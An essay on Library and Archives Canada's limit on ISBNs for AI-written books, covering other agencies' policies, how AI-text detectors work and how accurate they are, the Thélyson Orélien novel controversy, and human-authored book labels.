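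Under another international rule, a publisher that joins the ISBN system after it has started publishing must assign numbers to all its earlier books. If the 500-title operation began with Kindle e-books and registered with LAC a year later, it would have to request at least 500 numbers at once, and LAC's limit would presumably keep it from complying.

### Publishers who work in French

LAC's rule doesn't cover publishers who get their ISBNs from BAnQ. Under BAnQ's guide to the ISBN, private publishers should apply three to four weeks before printing, and self-publishing authors should apply in their own names unless they have registered a company. The guide's rules for private publishers set no condition on how a book is written. But the guide dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and BAnQ may have adopted a rule on AI since then. EconoTimes mentions no Quebec counterpart in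 its report on LAC's rule.

If BAnQ has no such rule, Canada treats two otherwise identical books differently depending on their language. The man in Halifax would have to declare a human author for a detective novel in English. If he published only in French, he would apply to BAnQ and could get ten ISBNs without saying anything about AI.

A bilingual company might be able to choose between LAC and BAnQ, because it picks its language group when it first requests ISBNs. As the guide is worded, a company with one French title and 499 English ones could get all its numbers from BAnQ. But LAC describes the boundary slightly differently, sending only French-only publishers to BAnQ, and BAnQ could well turn such a company down.

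BAnQ could easily copy LAC's declaration by adding a line to its application form. A limit would be harder to fit into its system, because publishers get their ISBNs in long lists and assign them without contacting BAnQ again.

### Other ways to handle volume

Amazon's cap applies to every self-publisher, whether or not they use AI. CoinGeek reports that Amazon expected its lower limits on new titles to affect only a handful of publishers, who would receive a notice and could ask for an exception. The cap is easy to enforce because Amazon only has to count uploads, and it covers e-books that have no ISBN, but it is weak because it is so high. Amazon also privately asks publishers about AI-generated content, which neither reduces the number of such books nor helps buyers avoid them.

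Some national ISBN agencies had begun to receive requests for AI-generated books by their 2023 meeting in Rabat, which brought together 30 agencies. Publishers declared that some of these books were AI-generated, but others were less obvious. The International Publishers Association concluded that the industry needed better definitions and would have to develop policies with the World Intellectual Property Organization. The agencies met again in Madrid in September 2026, less than a month before LAC modified its page. The International ISBN Agency announced no common rule on AI in its front-page notice about that meeting.

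South Korea has gone furthest, and it started from a different problem, which is that publishers there can earn money from books nobody reads. They must give the National Library of Korea two copies of every book with an ISBN, and the library pays them the price of one. A publisher that priced its books at the equivalent of C$10 and deposited 9,000 titles a year would collect C$90,000. Dawn's *It took me an hour to write a book with AI* (2026) reports that the library issued 419,534 ISBNs in 2025, up 13.5% from the year before, after five years of growth averaging about 2%.

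In February 2026, the library refused deposits from an AI publisher that releases 9,000 titles a year (Library Learning Space, 2026). It was the first time the library had turned away AI publications. Dawn identifies the publisher as Luminary Books and reports that the library rejected 395 e-books. The library found them too short, too repetitive, or made up of reused public material.

Luminary Books uses AI openly, but the library didn't need to know that to refuse the books, because a librarian can see that a book is short and repetitive by opening it. The library could have refused a person's book for the same reasons, and those reasons wouldn't have excluded a good book by an AI.

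The law has since become more specific. In May, the National Assembly passed an amendment that allows the library's director to decline AI-generated publications after a committee has reviewed them (Library Learning Space (2026) calls them "one-click publications"). The library also planned to inspect deposits more closely from publishers with above-average ISBN counts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deposit of Mass-Produced AI Books Curbed*. This plan uses a high ISBN count as a warning sign, which works only as long as publishers keep asking for ISBNs. If Korea rationed ISBNs, some mass producers would stop asking for them, and the library would lose track of those producers.

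Canada can't adopt the main part of the Korean remedy, withholding payment for deposit copies, because it doesn't pay for them. Canadian publishers send the copies at their own expense, so a mass producer has a reason to avoid legal deposit altogether. But the Korean amendment also addresses whether a national library has to keep these books, which LAC's rule does not.

### Recording AI use in the book's data

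LAC could instead give an ISBN to every eligible book and require the publisher to state how it used AI. Much of what this would require already exists. Publishers describe their books to shops and wholesalers in a standard data format called ONIX, and EDItEUR, which maintains it, has issued advice on recording the use of AI in it. BookNet Canada's *Aspects of AI in ONIX* (2023) recommended that advice to Canadian publishers almost three years before LAC's rule. The minimum data for registering an ISBN include nothing about AI, so LAC would have to add a question. It could ask about each book when the publisher assigns the ISBN, instead of asking the publisher once at registration.

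Library cataloguers have started doing something similar. *Robots in the Catalog*, by Oliver and Echols, explains the guidance American libraries share. Under this guidance, a cataloguer treats the AI as a related work instead of an author, lists the people who used it or edited its output, and adds notes and genre terms. Readers can find an ordinary note only by keyword, and a subject heading for AI would put a detective novel by a chatbot among books about chatbots. A genre term such as "computer-generated literature" avoids both problems.

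Libraries still vary a good deal in how they handle books made with AI. Oliver and Echols compare three American university libraries. One sends the books back to the vendor, another mentions the AI in the summary, which most readers see first, and the third always describes how much AI the book involved or seems to have involved. Spain's national library, the Biblioteca Nacional de España, has its own guide, *Catalogación de monografías con contenido generado por inteligencia artificial* (2025).

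A data field for marking AI-made books would rely on publishers to be honest, and some lie. Oliver and Echols describe AI-made books that claim to have human authors, and one that contains a long biography of a nonexistent photographer, with AI-generated self-portraits. Someone who goes to that much trouble won't mark the book as AI-made. LAC's declaration has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because a publisher who admits to AI-generated books may get fewer ISBNs. A publisher who admitted it in a data field might lose some sales but would still get the ISBNs.

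LAC can also correct a false entry. The International ISBN Agency's *National agencies* lists correcting a book's data, when somebody proves that they are wrong, as one of an agency's duties. If readers showed that a chatbot had written a guide to wild mushrooms, LAC could amend the record, and every shop and library that used the record could act on the change. LAC would have no ISBN record to amend if it had refused the guide an ISBN and the publisher had sold it on Amazon without one.

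Bowker has tried another approach as one of the first partners of Amlet, a platform where authors and publishers register and timestamp their works to prove authorship, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). A timestamp is good evidence that a text existed on a certain day. That could help Catherine Tsalikis show that her biography came before its imitation, but a person can timestamp a chatbot's novel as easily as one they wrote.

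Better data wouldn't reduce LAC's workload. The operation with 500 titles would still request 1,000 ISBNs a year. If ISBN Canada is concerned about the volume of requests, adding a box to the form wouldn't reduce it and would make each request slightly longer.

### Whether an ISBN should be neutral

Some would object to LAC's limit on principle, because an ISBN is supposed to tell one product from another and a numbering system works best when it leaves nothing out. The ISO standard, *Information and documentation* (2017), applies to "monographic publications (books), not to textual works (content)". A national agency's duties are to register numbers, keep the data accurate and share them, not to judge how a book was made. Critics could also object on practical grounds, since AI-made books without ISBNs still exist and are harder for libraries and researchers to count.

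The wording of the standard supports this less than it seems to, because it establishes only that an ISBN refers to a product, not which products should get one. Some rules do depend on content. For instance, an e-book app qualifies only if it has significant text. The International ISBN Agency also accepts that practice differs between countries, and it refers publishers to their national agency when it's unclear whether a product qualifies.

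Some agencies apply much broader tests than a word count. Mexico's national agency can refuse an occasional publication it judges to lack permanent interest, according to the Universidad de Guadalajara's *Guía de usuario para el trámite de obtención de ISBN* (2026). This gives the agency more discretion than LAC has under its AI rule, and it requires a judgment about the publication's value, which LAC avoids.

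The usual reply is that LAC provides a free public service and may attach conditions to it. It already denies ISBNs to sudoku books and publishers based abroad, and taxpayers have no obvious duty to supply a thousand free ISBNs a year to someone who makes books with a chatbot. This is a convincing argument against unlimited free ISBNs.

A limit on ISBNs is harder to justify when publishers have no other way to get them. Library and Archives Canada (LAC) is the only agency that an English-language publisher in Canada can use. A publisher that reaches LAC's limit can't pay for more numbers, and international rules prevent it from buying them in another country unless it sets up operations there.

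LAC could remove that difficulty by charging for ISBNs above a generous free allowance. The international rules let agencies recover their costs, and a fee would discourage mass production without anyone having to decide who wrote what. The man in Halifax would pay nothing for his two numbers. But a traditional publisher with 200 human-written titles a year might also have to pay, unless the allowance grew with its record of legal deposit or sales.

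## How well AI-written text can be detected

Unlike a fee on all large ISBN orders, LAC's limit depends on who wrote the books. It applies only to those whose content comes mainly from AI, so a publisher who wants more ISBNs has a reason to hide that. One possible check is an AI detector. The best detectors are now very accurate on text copied straight from a chatbot, but much less useful when a person and an AI worked on the same sentences.

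### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are classifiers. A developer collects many texts by people and many by AI, labels them, and trains a model to tell them apart. The choice of examples matters a lot, because a classifier trained only on novels by people and business emails by AI would mostly learn to separate novels from emails.

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram Labs describe how they train their classifier. They pair a human text, such as a restaurant review, with an AI text of similar length on the same subject, so that authorship is the main difference between them. They then look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags as AI-written, and retrain it on these and new AI counterparts. A classifier also needs new examples when new AI models come out, because it may not recognise a style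 missing from its training data.

Another method measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and chatbots tend to pick likely words. A detector can run a text through such a model and check the probability it gives each word. The usual measure is perplexity, which for four words is the fourth root of 1 divided by the product of their probabilities.

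If four words in a chatbot's sentence had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product would be 1/64, and the perplexity would be the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. That means the words were about as hard to predict as if each had been picked at random from three equally likely words. If a novelist's four words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/100, 1/5 and 1/20, the perplexity would be about 11.9.

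This method doesn't require a collection of AI texts, but somebody has to choose a cut-off, and plain human prose can fall below it. Famous prose can too, because a model can easily predict a book that appeared many times in its training data. That may be why Victor Hugo's writing failed an AI check in an informal experiment that Jean-Jacques Dulin posted on LinkedIn. *IA & littérature* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Maupassant and Baudelaire scored 100% human on Pangram. Hugo's result is weak evidence of how a new novel would score, since no model has been trained on it.

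The third method, watermarking, works only if the company that makes the AI cooperates. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the AI more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If the lists are equally long, a person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, and would use 130 or more by chance less than once in 50,000 tries.

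Google has used a different watermark, SynthID, in its Gemini chatbot. But a watermark only identifies text from systems that use it, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave it out. The man in Halifax could therefore have an AI-written detective novel with no watermark.

### Edited and mixed text

All these methods rely on patterns that build up over many words. Replacing every third word disrupts these patterns and removes many of the green words that a watermark depends on. Books only partly written by AI are also harder to check, because one AI-drafted chapter out of thirty would barely change the score for the whole novel. A detector therefore has to test short passages separately, and each contains less evidence.

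It's also unclear how detectors should classify human writing that AI has polished. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi had AI polish human-written texts to different degrees and found that detectors often flagged even lightly polished ones as AI-generated. LAC allows grammar checking, so such a flag could be a false positive under its rule even if the detector correctly picked up traces of AI.

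Some researchers now try to estimate how much AI changed a text, as Katherine Thai and colleagues, working with Pangram, did in *EditLens* (2025). Their model scored 94.7% with two categories and 90.4% when it had to separate human, AI and mixed writing, on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 100% is perfect. Such an estimate would suit LAC's word "primarily" better than a yes or no, although LAC would still have to choose a cut-off.

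Such an estimate would still apply only to the final wording. A detector would probably flag the memoir of the woman who had an AI rewrite every line of her draft, but not that of the woman who rewrote every line of an AI's draft. A text detector also can't check the illustrations in a picture book.

### What the tests found

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one based on a model called RoBERTa. They tested them on nearly 2,000 human-written passages, including extracts from novels, news stories, reviews and résumés, and on counterparts written by several AI models.

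Pangram made almost no errors of either kind. Its error rates stayed low on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text rewritten by a "humanizer", a tool for evading detectors. Jabarian and Imas also found that only Pangram could keep false positives to one in 200 without missing much more AI text. The other two commercial products did less well, and the open-source detector did worst.

These results are far better than publishers' comments suggest. Alana Wilcox of Coach House Books told The Canadian Press that the existing tools have proven "unreliable and problematic in countless ways". She could be right about many of them, and Kobo had a similar experience with the detectors it tried. But AI detectors perform very differently on the same text, so a bad experience with one doesn't show that they all fail.

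The study is limited because most of its AI texts came straight from a model, its passages were much shorter than books, and AI companies have since replaced the models it used. For books, the best evidence that false positives are rare comes from Reimers and Waldfogel, who detected almost no AI text in e-books published before ChatGPT. Nobody can run a similar check for AI text that detectors miss, because there is no large set of recent books whose authorship is known for certain.

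*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, tested detectors on fiction in which AI imitated award-winning authors. The best detectors flagged 97% of the texts from a chatbot given instructions and examples, but only 3% of those from AI trained further on an author's own books. Few people who make cheap e-books are likely to do this extra training now, but an operation with 500 titles a year could spread the cost over all of them.

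#### Human readers

Some people are very good at spotting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested readers on 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Readers who seldom used AI did little better than guessing. Five people who often used it for writing did much better, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. They beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even on AI text that the researchers had paraphrased or humanized to hide its origin.

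The readers also explained their choices, citing words that AI favours, formality, a lack of originality and overly tidy clarity. An editor can discuss reasons like these with an author more easily than a percentage. But the result comes from a panel of five people reading short articles, so it doesn't show that a single editor's suspicion about a novel is right. LAC would also need many readers to check whole books this way.

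#### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from a 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays from an English test for foreign students through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% of them as AI-written. The detectors did much better on essays by American eighth-graders. Many of them relied on predictability to identify AI text, and learners' writing tends to be predictable because they use common words and simple constructions. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the learners' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI-written.

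Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) later trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and found no bias against non-native speakers. That shows the bias is avoidable, although their detectors had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same kind of essay. Emi and Spero also reported no such bias in Pangram's classifier, but they were testing their own product. The 2023 figure is a poor guide to the best detectors of 2026. Still, all these studies used English, and LAC serves people who publish in dozens of languages.

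### What the error rates mean for 10,000 applications

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations if most books are human-written. Suppose LAC ran the books in 10,000 ISBN applications through a detector. LAC hasn't published the real figures, so the numbers of books and the first two error rates in this table are assumptions. The last row uses the 0.04% false-positive rate from Pangram's own evaluation.

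| AI-written books | AI books caught | Human books wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 4% |
| 500 | 90% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 500 | 90% | 0.04% | 450 | About 4 | Under 1% |

In the first case, a flag is strong evidence, though 80 people would still have to defend books they wrote themselves. In the second, a flagged book is slightly more likely to be by a person than by an AI. The detector catches 90% of the 500 AI books, which is 450, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 human books, which is 475.

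The last row assumes one test per book. If LAC tested 200 passages from each novel and acted on a single flag, a 0.04% error rate per passage would wrongly flag about 730 of the 9,500 human-written novels, assuming errors fell at random. LAC could avoid most of these errors by acting only when a detector flagged a large part of a book, which would also fit the word "primarily" better.

LAC would need the text to test a book, and many publishers request ISBNs before the book is finished. It could test the copies it receives under legal deposit, but those books would already have ISBNs.

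### Drafts, version histories and metadata

If a detector wrongly flags a book, its author needs another way to show who wrote it, and drafts are the obvious one. A novelist who can show an outline, three versions and an editor's comments on each has a good case, particularly if the comments explain changes in the story between versions.

Version histories are more detailed. Google Docs, for example, keeps earlier versions of a document and records when it changed. A chapter written over several weeks, with deletions and revisions, looks different from one pasted in all at once. But people also paste in chapters they wrote in another program, and a patient cheat can retype a chatbot's text.

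Metadata are details stored with a file, such as the author's name, the dates it was created and last saved, and the program that produced it. A Word document can also record the number of saves and the total editing time. A file exported from a chatbot may carry a sign of the software that made it. But people can alter metadata, and copying a novel into a new document leaves most of them behind. Metadata also describe the whole file better than they describe any sentence in it.

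The most useful evidence would often be an old copy that someone else has kept. If an author emailed a manuscript to a friend in 2019, the email provider's date is hard to fake, and no chatbot of that time could have written a good novel.

### The case of *C'était ça ou mourir*

The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), was first about an AI detector, then about missing drafts, and finally about metadata. Orélien was born in Haiti, left after the 2010 earthquake and settled in Quebec. His novel is about a Haitian teacher who escapes the gangs and travels through a dozen countries on the way to Canada.

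The novel won the Prix Méduse in the summer of 2026, according to Le Nouvelliste's *L'écrivain haïtien Thélyson Orélien décroche le prix Méduse 2026* (2026). It also won the Prix du Roman Fnac and was a contender for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. Publishers planned translations in more than 20 countries.

#### The accusation

On 21 September, an anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude alleged that AI had written almost the entire book. The account had run more than twenty passages through Pangram, including the first two chapters, and nearly all came back as "100% AI". The account had 92 followers, according to *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026), but its post had 2.5 million views by the next day.

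Casaux (2026) explains in *IA ou pas ?* that the account raised Pangram's stated false-positive rate of 0.0041% to the power of 20 to show how unlikely a mistake was. The result has 87 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Casaux objects that the twenty passages came from one book, so they were not independent tests. If something in Orélien's style caused a false positive in one passage, it could do the same in all twenty.

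The false positive rate is also uncertain. De Vignemont gives Pangram's estimate as 1 in 10,000, more than twice the figure the account used, and notes that the rate can vary with the language of the text. She calls this "not negligible". The risk is nearly negligible for one book chosen at random, but testing 500 human-written novels at that rate would carry about a 5% chance of at least one false accusation. It therefore matters how many novels the account had tested before this one. By mid-October it was alleging that two other authors had used AI.

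Baba Aissa (2026), in *Le roman phénomène de la rentrée littéraire est accusé d'être généré*, argued the day after the post that detectors can never really settle whether a text was generated. Newsrooms ran the novel through other detectors and got conflicting results. This is weaker evidence in Orélien's favour than it sounds, because some detectors are much worse than others, and a bad one's result may differ from a good one's simply because it is wrong.

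The Goncourt Academy removed the novel from its selection on 25 September. It also had the other 15 books run through Pangram. Its president said they passed easily, apart from "a few ridiculous dregs" that he didn't identify. This suggests that Pangram doesn't flag French literary fiction in general. But 15 books can't rule out a problem with one unusual style, and nobody has independently confirmed that people wrote all 15.

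People bought the book despite the scandal. On 30 September, Chauvin (2026) reported in *Ce roman controversé exclu de la sélection du Goncourt* that it was the best-selling novel in France, ahead of one by Marc Levy.

#### The accusers

Le Figaro identified one of the people behind the account as Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist at the paper who has written books against "woke" culture. Fitoussi had earlier denied this to the news agency AFP. Pierre-Thomas Eckert, a researcher in moral philosophy, then named himself as another founder in *Qui se cache vraiment derrière l'affaire Thélyson Orélien ?* (Bloj, 2026). Eckert wrote that the group had agreed to stay anonymous so that readers would judge only the facts, and that he wanted the fight against AI-generated writing to cross party lines.

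De Vignemont thinks politics explains much of the affair. In her view, the accusers stood to gain from discrediting a Black immigrant author whom the literary establishment was about to honour for a novel about migration. That could explain why they picked this book, and it's a good reason to ask what else they tested, but it doesn't affect whether Pangram was right about the text.

#### The denial

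Orélien answered on 13 October in a statement titled "Ce roman que j'ai écrit" ("This novel that I wrote"). He called the accusations "slander and heresy" and wrote that no machine had created a single sentence of the book. He said he had begun it in late 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

In the same statement he admitted to plagiarism in some early work, after journalists had found paragraphs nearly identical to other people's. He called these unacceptable mistakes of his youth. The admission makes it harder to rely on his word alone, but copying years ago isn't evidence that he used a chatbot for this book.

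Thélyson Orélien's publisher, Boréal, had suspended promotion of his novel in September, citing concern for his well-being. Orélien and Boréal had also begun collecting records to show how he wrote it. On 14 October, Boréal said it had nothing that established with certainty that AI was used, according to Le Nouvelliste's *L'éditeur québécois Boréal maintient son soutien à Thélyson Orélien après son démenti* (2026). It kept the book on sale.

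Boréal had no proof of the opposite either. *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) reports that Boréal had only the author's word for the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, when its team received it. Chatbots had been widely available for almost three years by then.

#### The metadata and the break

A week later Boréal reversed its position. It had gathered the working versions of the novel and hired an outside party to analyse them. The analysis found "traces of AI tags in the metadata of certain documents", according to The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026). On 21 October, Boréal announced that AI had played a part in the writing and that it was ending its relationship with Orélien.

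According to MTL Blog's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after saying it found evidence* (2026), Boréal also said it would not publish any more of his books or reprint the novel, which had been due for a new printing that week. But the publisher didn't know how much AI he had used, and expected never to find out.

Orélien told the newspaper Libération that he had learned of the announcement a few minutes before it came out. He said he had used AI for "research" (Bossa, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches après sa rupture*). He still maintained that he had written the book himself, a denial RTL used for its headline, *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

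Whether Orélien contradicted himself depends partly on the wording of his assurance to Boréal. Bossa quotes Boréal as saying that he had assured it he had never used AI. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) includes the rest of the sentence, "for the creation of his novel". An author who asked a chatbot about border crossings in Central America might honestly give that assurance, but Boréal might still feel misled, since research is part of creating a novel about migration.

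The metadata are better evidence than a detector's score in one respect, because they don't depend on Orélien's style. But they don't show exactly what the AI did, as Legouge (2026) notes in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*. Boréal hasn't said which metadata it means. A tag in a file of research notes would fit Orélien's account. A tag in a finished chapter's file would be more damaging, though it might still come from a tool that had only checked the spelling.

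Together, the detector results and the metadata are stronger evidence that AI contributed to the text than either is alone. They don't prove the X account's allegation that AI wrote almost the whole novel. Boréal didn't make that claim, even though it had the working files and an outside analyst.

Readers could learn much more from a dated copy of the 2019 draft. If its sentences matched the published ones, AI could hardly have written them. If the story matched but the sentences didn't, Orélien might have rewritten the book himself or had AI do it. If the detector Pangram flagged pages from 2019 as AI, that would show it mistakes his style for AI writing. Boréal says its attempt to collect evidence with him was inconclusive, and that he then announced he would provide nothing more.

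## Declarations, contracts and trust

Boréal relied on its novelist's word and hired an outside analyst only after strangers had publicly accused him. Most publishers also rely on their authors' word. LAC likewise doesn't ask for evidence when a publisher declares that a human wrote a book.

### What publishers told The Canadian Press

Two days after Boréal dropped Orélien, The Canadian Press reported how other Canadian publishers try to keep AI-written books off their lists. Coach House Books, a literary press in Toronto, asks authors to affirm in their contracts that their book "does not contain AI-generated material". Its editorial director, Alana Wilcox, said that "there is no reliable way to police this".

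Coach House's authors make a promise that is stricter than LAC's limit, since a single AI-drafted chapter would break it. If they keep it, the press's declaration to LAC is also true, but the press has no sure way of knowing whether they have.

Avis reports that ECW Press, also in Toronto, relies on the warranty clause in its contracts. A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true. Authors have long warranted that their work is original and doesn't libel anyone. If a warranty is false, the publisher can claim its losses from the author, and many contracts also let it cancel the book and recover the advance.

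An older warranty may not mention AI, so an author could argue that a chapter written by a chatbot is original because nobody has published those sentences before. The publisher would answer that "original" means the author's own work. Coach House's wording avoids that dispute.

Publishers have practical reasons for not using AI detectors. Wilcox considers the tools unreliable, though that is too harsh on the best of them. Lisa Quinn of the Association of Canadian Publishers says they offer "truthiness rather than truth", Avis reports. "Truthiness" is the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for what feels true, whether or not it is. Quinn means that a detector gives only the likelihood that AI was used.

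An editor's suspicion about a chapter is also only a judgment of likelihood, and it would be odd to tell editors to ignore it. A high detector score could be a good reason to ask an author for early drafts. Quinn's objection is much stronger when a publisher is deciding whether to cancel a book, because a score of 82% is only a likelihood and the publisher must either cancel the contract or keep it.

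The Irish Times' *After the Shy Girl controversy, where does publishing’s AI problem leave authors* (2026) reports that the novelist Andrea Bartz ran some of her own writing through a checker called Ace, which gave it a score suggesting AI use and then offered to "humanise" it. One bad result doesn't discredit other detectors, but a company has an obvious conflict of interest if it sells both AI detection and a service that rewrites the text it flags.

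Coach House also objects on principle. Wilcox told The Canadian Press that it doesn't want to support systems "trained on stolen material — our books". Detectors are AI systems too, so this objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate one. She didn't name a product, and a developer could license all the human writing in its training data. But a detector also needs examples of AI writing, which usually come from chatbots trained on books, so a publisher that applies the principle strictly may never find an acceptable detector.

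The refusal has a drawback, because other people can still test the books. If Boréal had run Orélien's manuscript through a detector before strangers did, it could have asked him about the result in private.

Some publishers do test for AI use, and small American presses told Friedman what they found when they ran their authors' work through Pangram. From those conversations she guesses that 25% to 50% of books, particularly non-fiction, contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. That range includes uses that LAC permits, but it suggests that publishers who rely on trust alone miss a good deal of AI use.

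Publishers may also have a commercial reason not to check too closely for AI use. If readers turn out to be happy with AI-assisted fantasy and science fiction, publishers won't want to have shut themselves out of that market, according to an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. The Irish Times reports that most big publishers have no clear rules on how authors may use AI. Better detectors wouldn't solve this, because a publisher has to decide what it forbids before it can look for violations.

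### Who relies on whom

LAC relies on publishers to know who wrote their books, and the main Canadian literary prizes do the same. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller Prize, told The Canadian Press that publishers work closely with their authors and are better placed than a prize to tell whether an author used generative AI. The Writers' Trust also depends largely on publishers. The Canada Council for the Arts wanted to set "clear expectations" for the Governor General's awards and hoped to have a policy ready for the next competition. It had already issued guidance on AI in the projects it funds.

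Rabinovitch is right about some books, because an editor who works through three drafts with a novelist sees the paragraphs change and can ask why. But an editor often can't check what happened to a manuscript before it arrived. *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that Boréal was in this position with Orélien's novel. Such an editor knows little more than a prize jury does about how the author wrote the book.

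Publishers, in turn, rely on authors. If a press registers with LAC and enters a novel for the Giller, all three organizations may be repeating what the novelist told the press. They appear to have vouched for the novel, but their agreement adds no evidence unless one of them has checked.

Authors may also have to trust the other people who work on their books. The publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* after accusations that it contained AI-generated text, according to Bernoff's *The endgame of publishing’s AI-generated book problem*. Ballard says an editor put the AI text there. If so, an author in her position could promise in good faith that a book was entirely human-written without knowing that it contained AI text.

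A publisher also needs to ask its illustrators and translators whether they used AI, because LAC's limit covers their work. A novelist's warranty about the Spanish text of a novel does not cover how someone else produced the English version.

Authors who publish their own books have no separate publisher to check what they declare. Library and Archives Canada (LAC) has them register for themselves, so a novelist who works alone makes the declaration and is the only person who knows where the novel came from. There is no editor to notice if a chapter changes overnight, and no publishing contract with a warranty that a publisher could enforce.

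A self-publisher, unlike a company, can make a false declaration by accident only if he misunderstands the rule. But nobody else has any reason to ask him about it, so LAC's declaration has the least support in self-publishing, where AI-made books are most common. Kobo's trouble with these books came through its self-publishing service.

### Three declarations compared

The Writers' Union of Canada launched its Human Authored label about six weeks after LAC changed its page. The label also depends on a declaration, but one that differs from LAC's in almost every detail. The table compares both declarations with the kind of promise Coach House asks for.

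| | ISBN declaration | Contract warranty | Human Authored label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The publisher, or the author if self-publishing | The author | The author, who must belong to the union |
| To whom | LAC | The publisher | The union, and readers through the logo |
| How often | Once, on registering | For each contract | For each title |
| What checks it | LAC can ask for records but describes no test of authorship | The editor's own knowledge, and drafts if a dispute arises | Mainly the author's signed statement |
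| What a false one can cost | The ISBN account | The publisher's losses, often the advance, and future contracts | A claim for breach of the agreement, and the author's standing |

Of the three, only the warranty is made to someone who is likely to lose money if it is false. A press that has to pulp 3,000 printed copies of a novel knows what it has lost and whom to ask for it. LAC loses little when a publisher misuses two free ISBNs, and it would have to spend staff time to find out. The publisher that receives the warranty is therefore the most likely of the three to act on a false statement, though a small press may be unable to recover an advance its author has already spent.

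The label is more specific than LAC's declaration. According to The Writers' Union of Canada, authors make a legal declaration for each title and sign an agreement that it meets the definition. To register a book, they need its title, publisher, year, cover image and description, along with an ISBN or Amazon's identifier. The list doesn't include the manuscript. Because Amazon's identifier is enough, an author can register a Kindle e-book that has no ISBN and so falls outside LAC's rule.

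The union accepts only books published in 2020 or later, reasoning that hardly anyone published AI writing before then. It also doesn't supply stickers for copies already printed, so most books on a shop's shelves won't carry the logo even if their authors qualify for it.

Take-up will be limited at first. The union has almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). In Britain, the Society of Authors started a sister scheme in March 2026. Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026) reports that over 1,400 authors joined and registered more than 2,000 books within six months. The society hopes to extend the scheme to illustrated works and eventually to non-members.

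With numbers like these, a reader can't infer anything from a missing logo. Friedman reports one author's worry that shoppers might assume every unmarked book came from an AI. They would be wrong about nearly all older books, and about any new one whose author simply hadn't joined.

Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers considered an AI-free sticker and decided it was unworkable. They adopted a model contract that requires authors to disclose their use of AI. Such a contract doesn't inform buyers, but the publisher learns of any AI use before it prints the book, when it can still ask questions or decline.

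### The argument over the American label

The Canadian label follows one that the Authors Guild introduced in the United States in January 2025. The Guild first offered it to members and later opened it to other authors. Jane Friedman's main complaint, that certification means little without independent verification, applies to both labels, though scammers aren't her chief worry.

Friedman worries that legitimate authors may use AI more than they admit or believe that their own use doesn't count. She sees no evidence that readers will pay more for a certified book or that publishers are eager to certify theirs. She suspects that the label appeals to writers' anger and insecurity, and that having to advertise that one is human may come across as weakness. Her copy editor disagreed about demand, saying that as a keen reader of fiction she would "absolutely value" such a signal.

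Mary Rasenberger replied for the Authors Guild that members had asked for the label. She said the Guild would prefer a law requiring labels on AI-generated books, but Congress hadn't passed one, and Amazon wouldn't publish what authors told it about using AI. To guard against fraud, the Guild limits how many books a person can certify in a year and gives every title a number that anyone can look up. Non-members must also prove their identity and pay US$10 a title, according to the Guild's *Human Authored Certification*, while members pay nothing extra.

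An identity check and a ten-dollar fee would slow down an operation that publishes 500 titles a year, but they would not stop the people Friedman has in mind. A respected historian who let a chatbot write two chapters could pass the check and pay the fee.

For the historian, the Guild relies on the licence agreement. Rasenberger told Friedman that authors who register a book they know contains AI-generated text are liable for breach of contract and trademark infringement, and probably for consumer fraud. She thinks few would risk "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for a certificate that nobody requires. Because liability depends on what the author knew, an author whose editor added AI text without telling her is protected, but a dishonest author could also claim in court that she didn't know.

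The threat depends on whether the Guild can afford to sue. Rasenberger says any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no litigation fund, so it will save what remains of the fees. Checking a non-member's identity costs about US$2, which leaves US$8 per registration, so the Guild would need 12,500 paid registrations to cover one US$100,000 lawsuit. It can take cheaper steps first, such as sending warning letters and asking Amazon to take a book down, and these will probably be the usual penalties.

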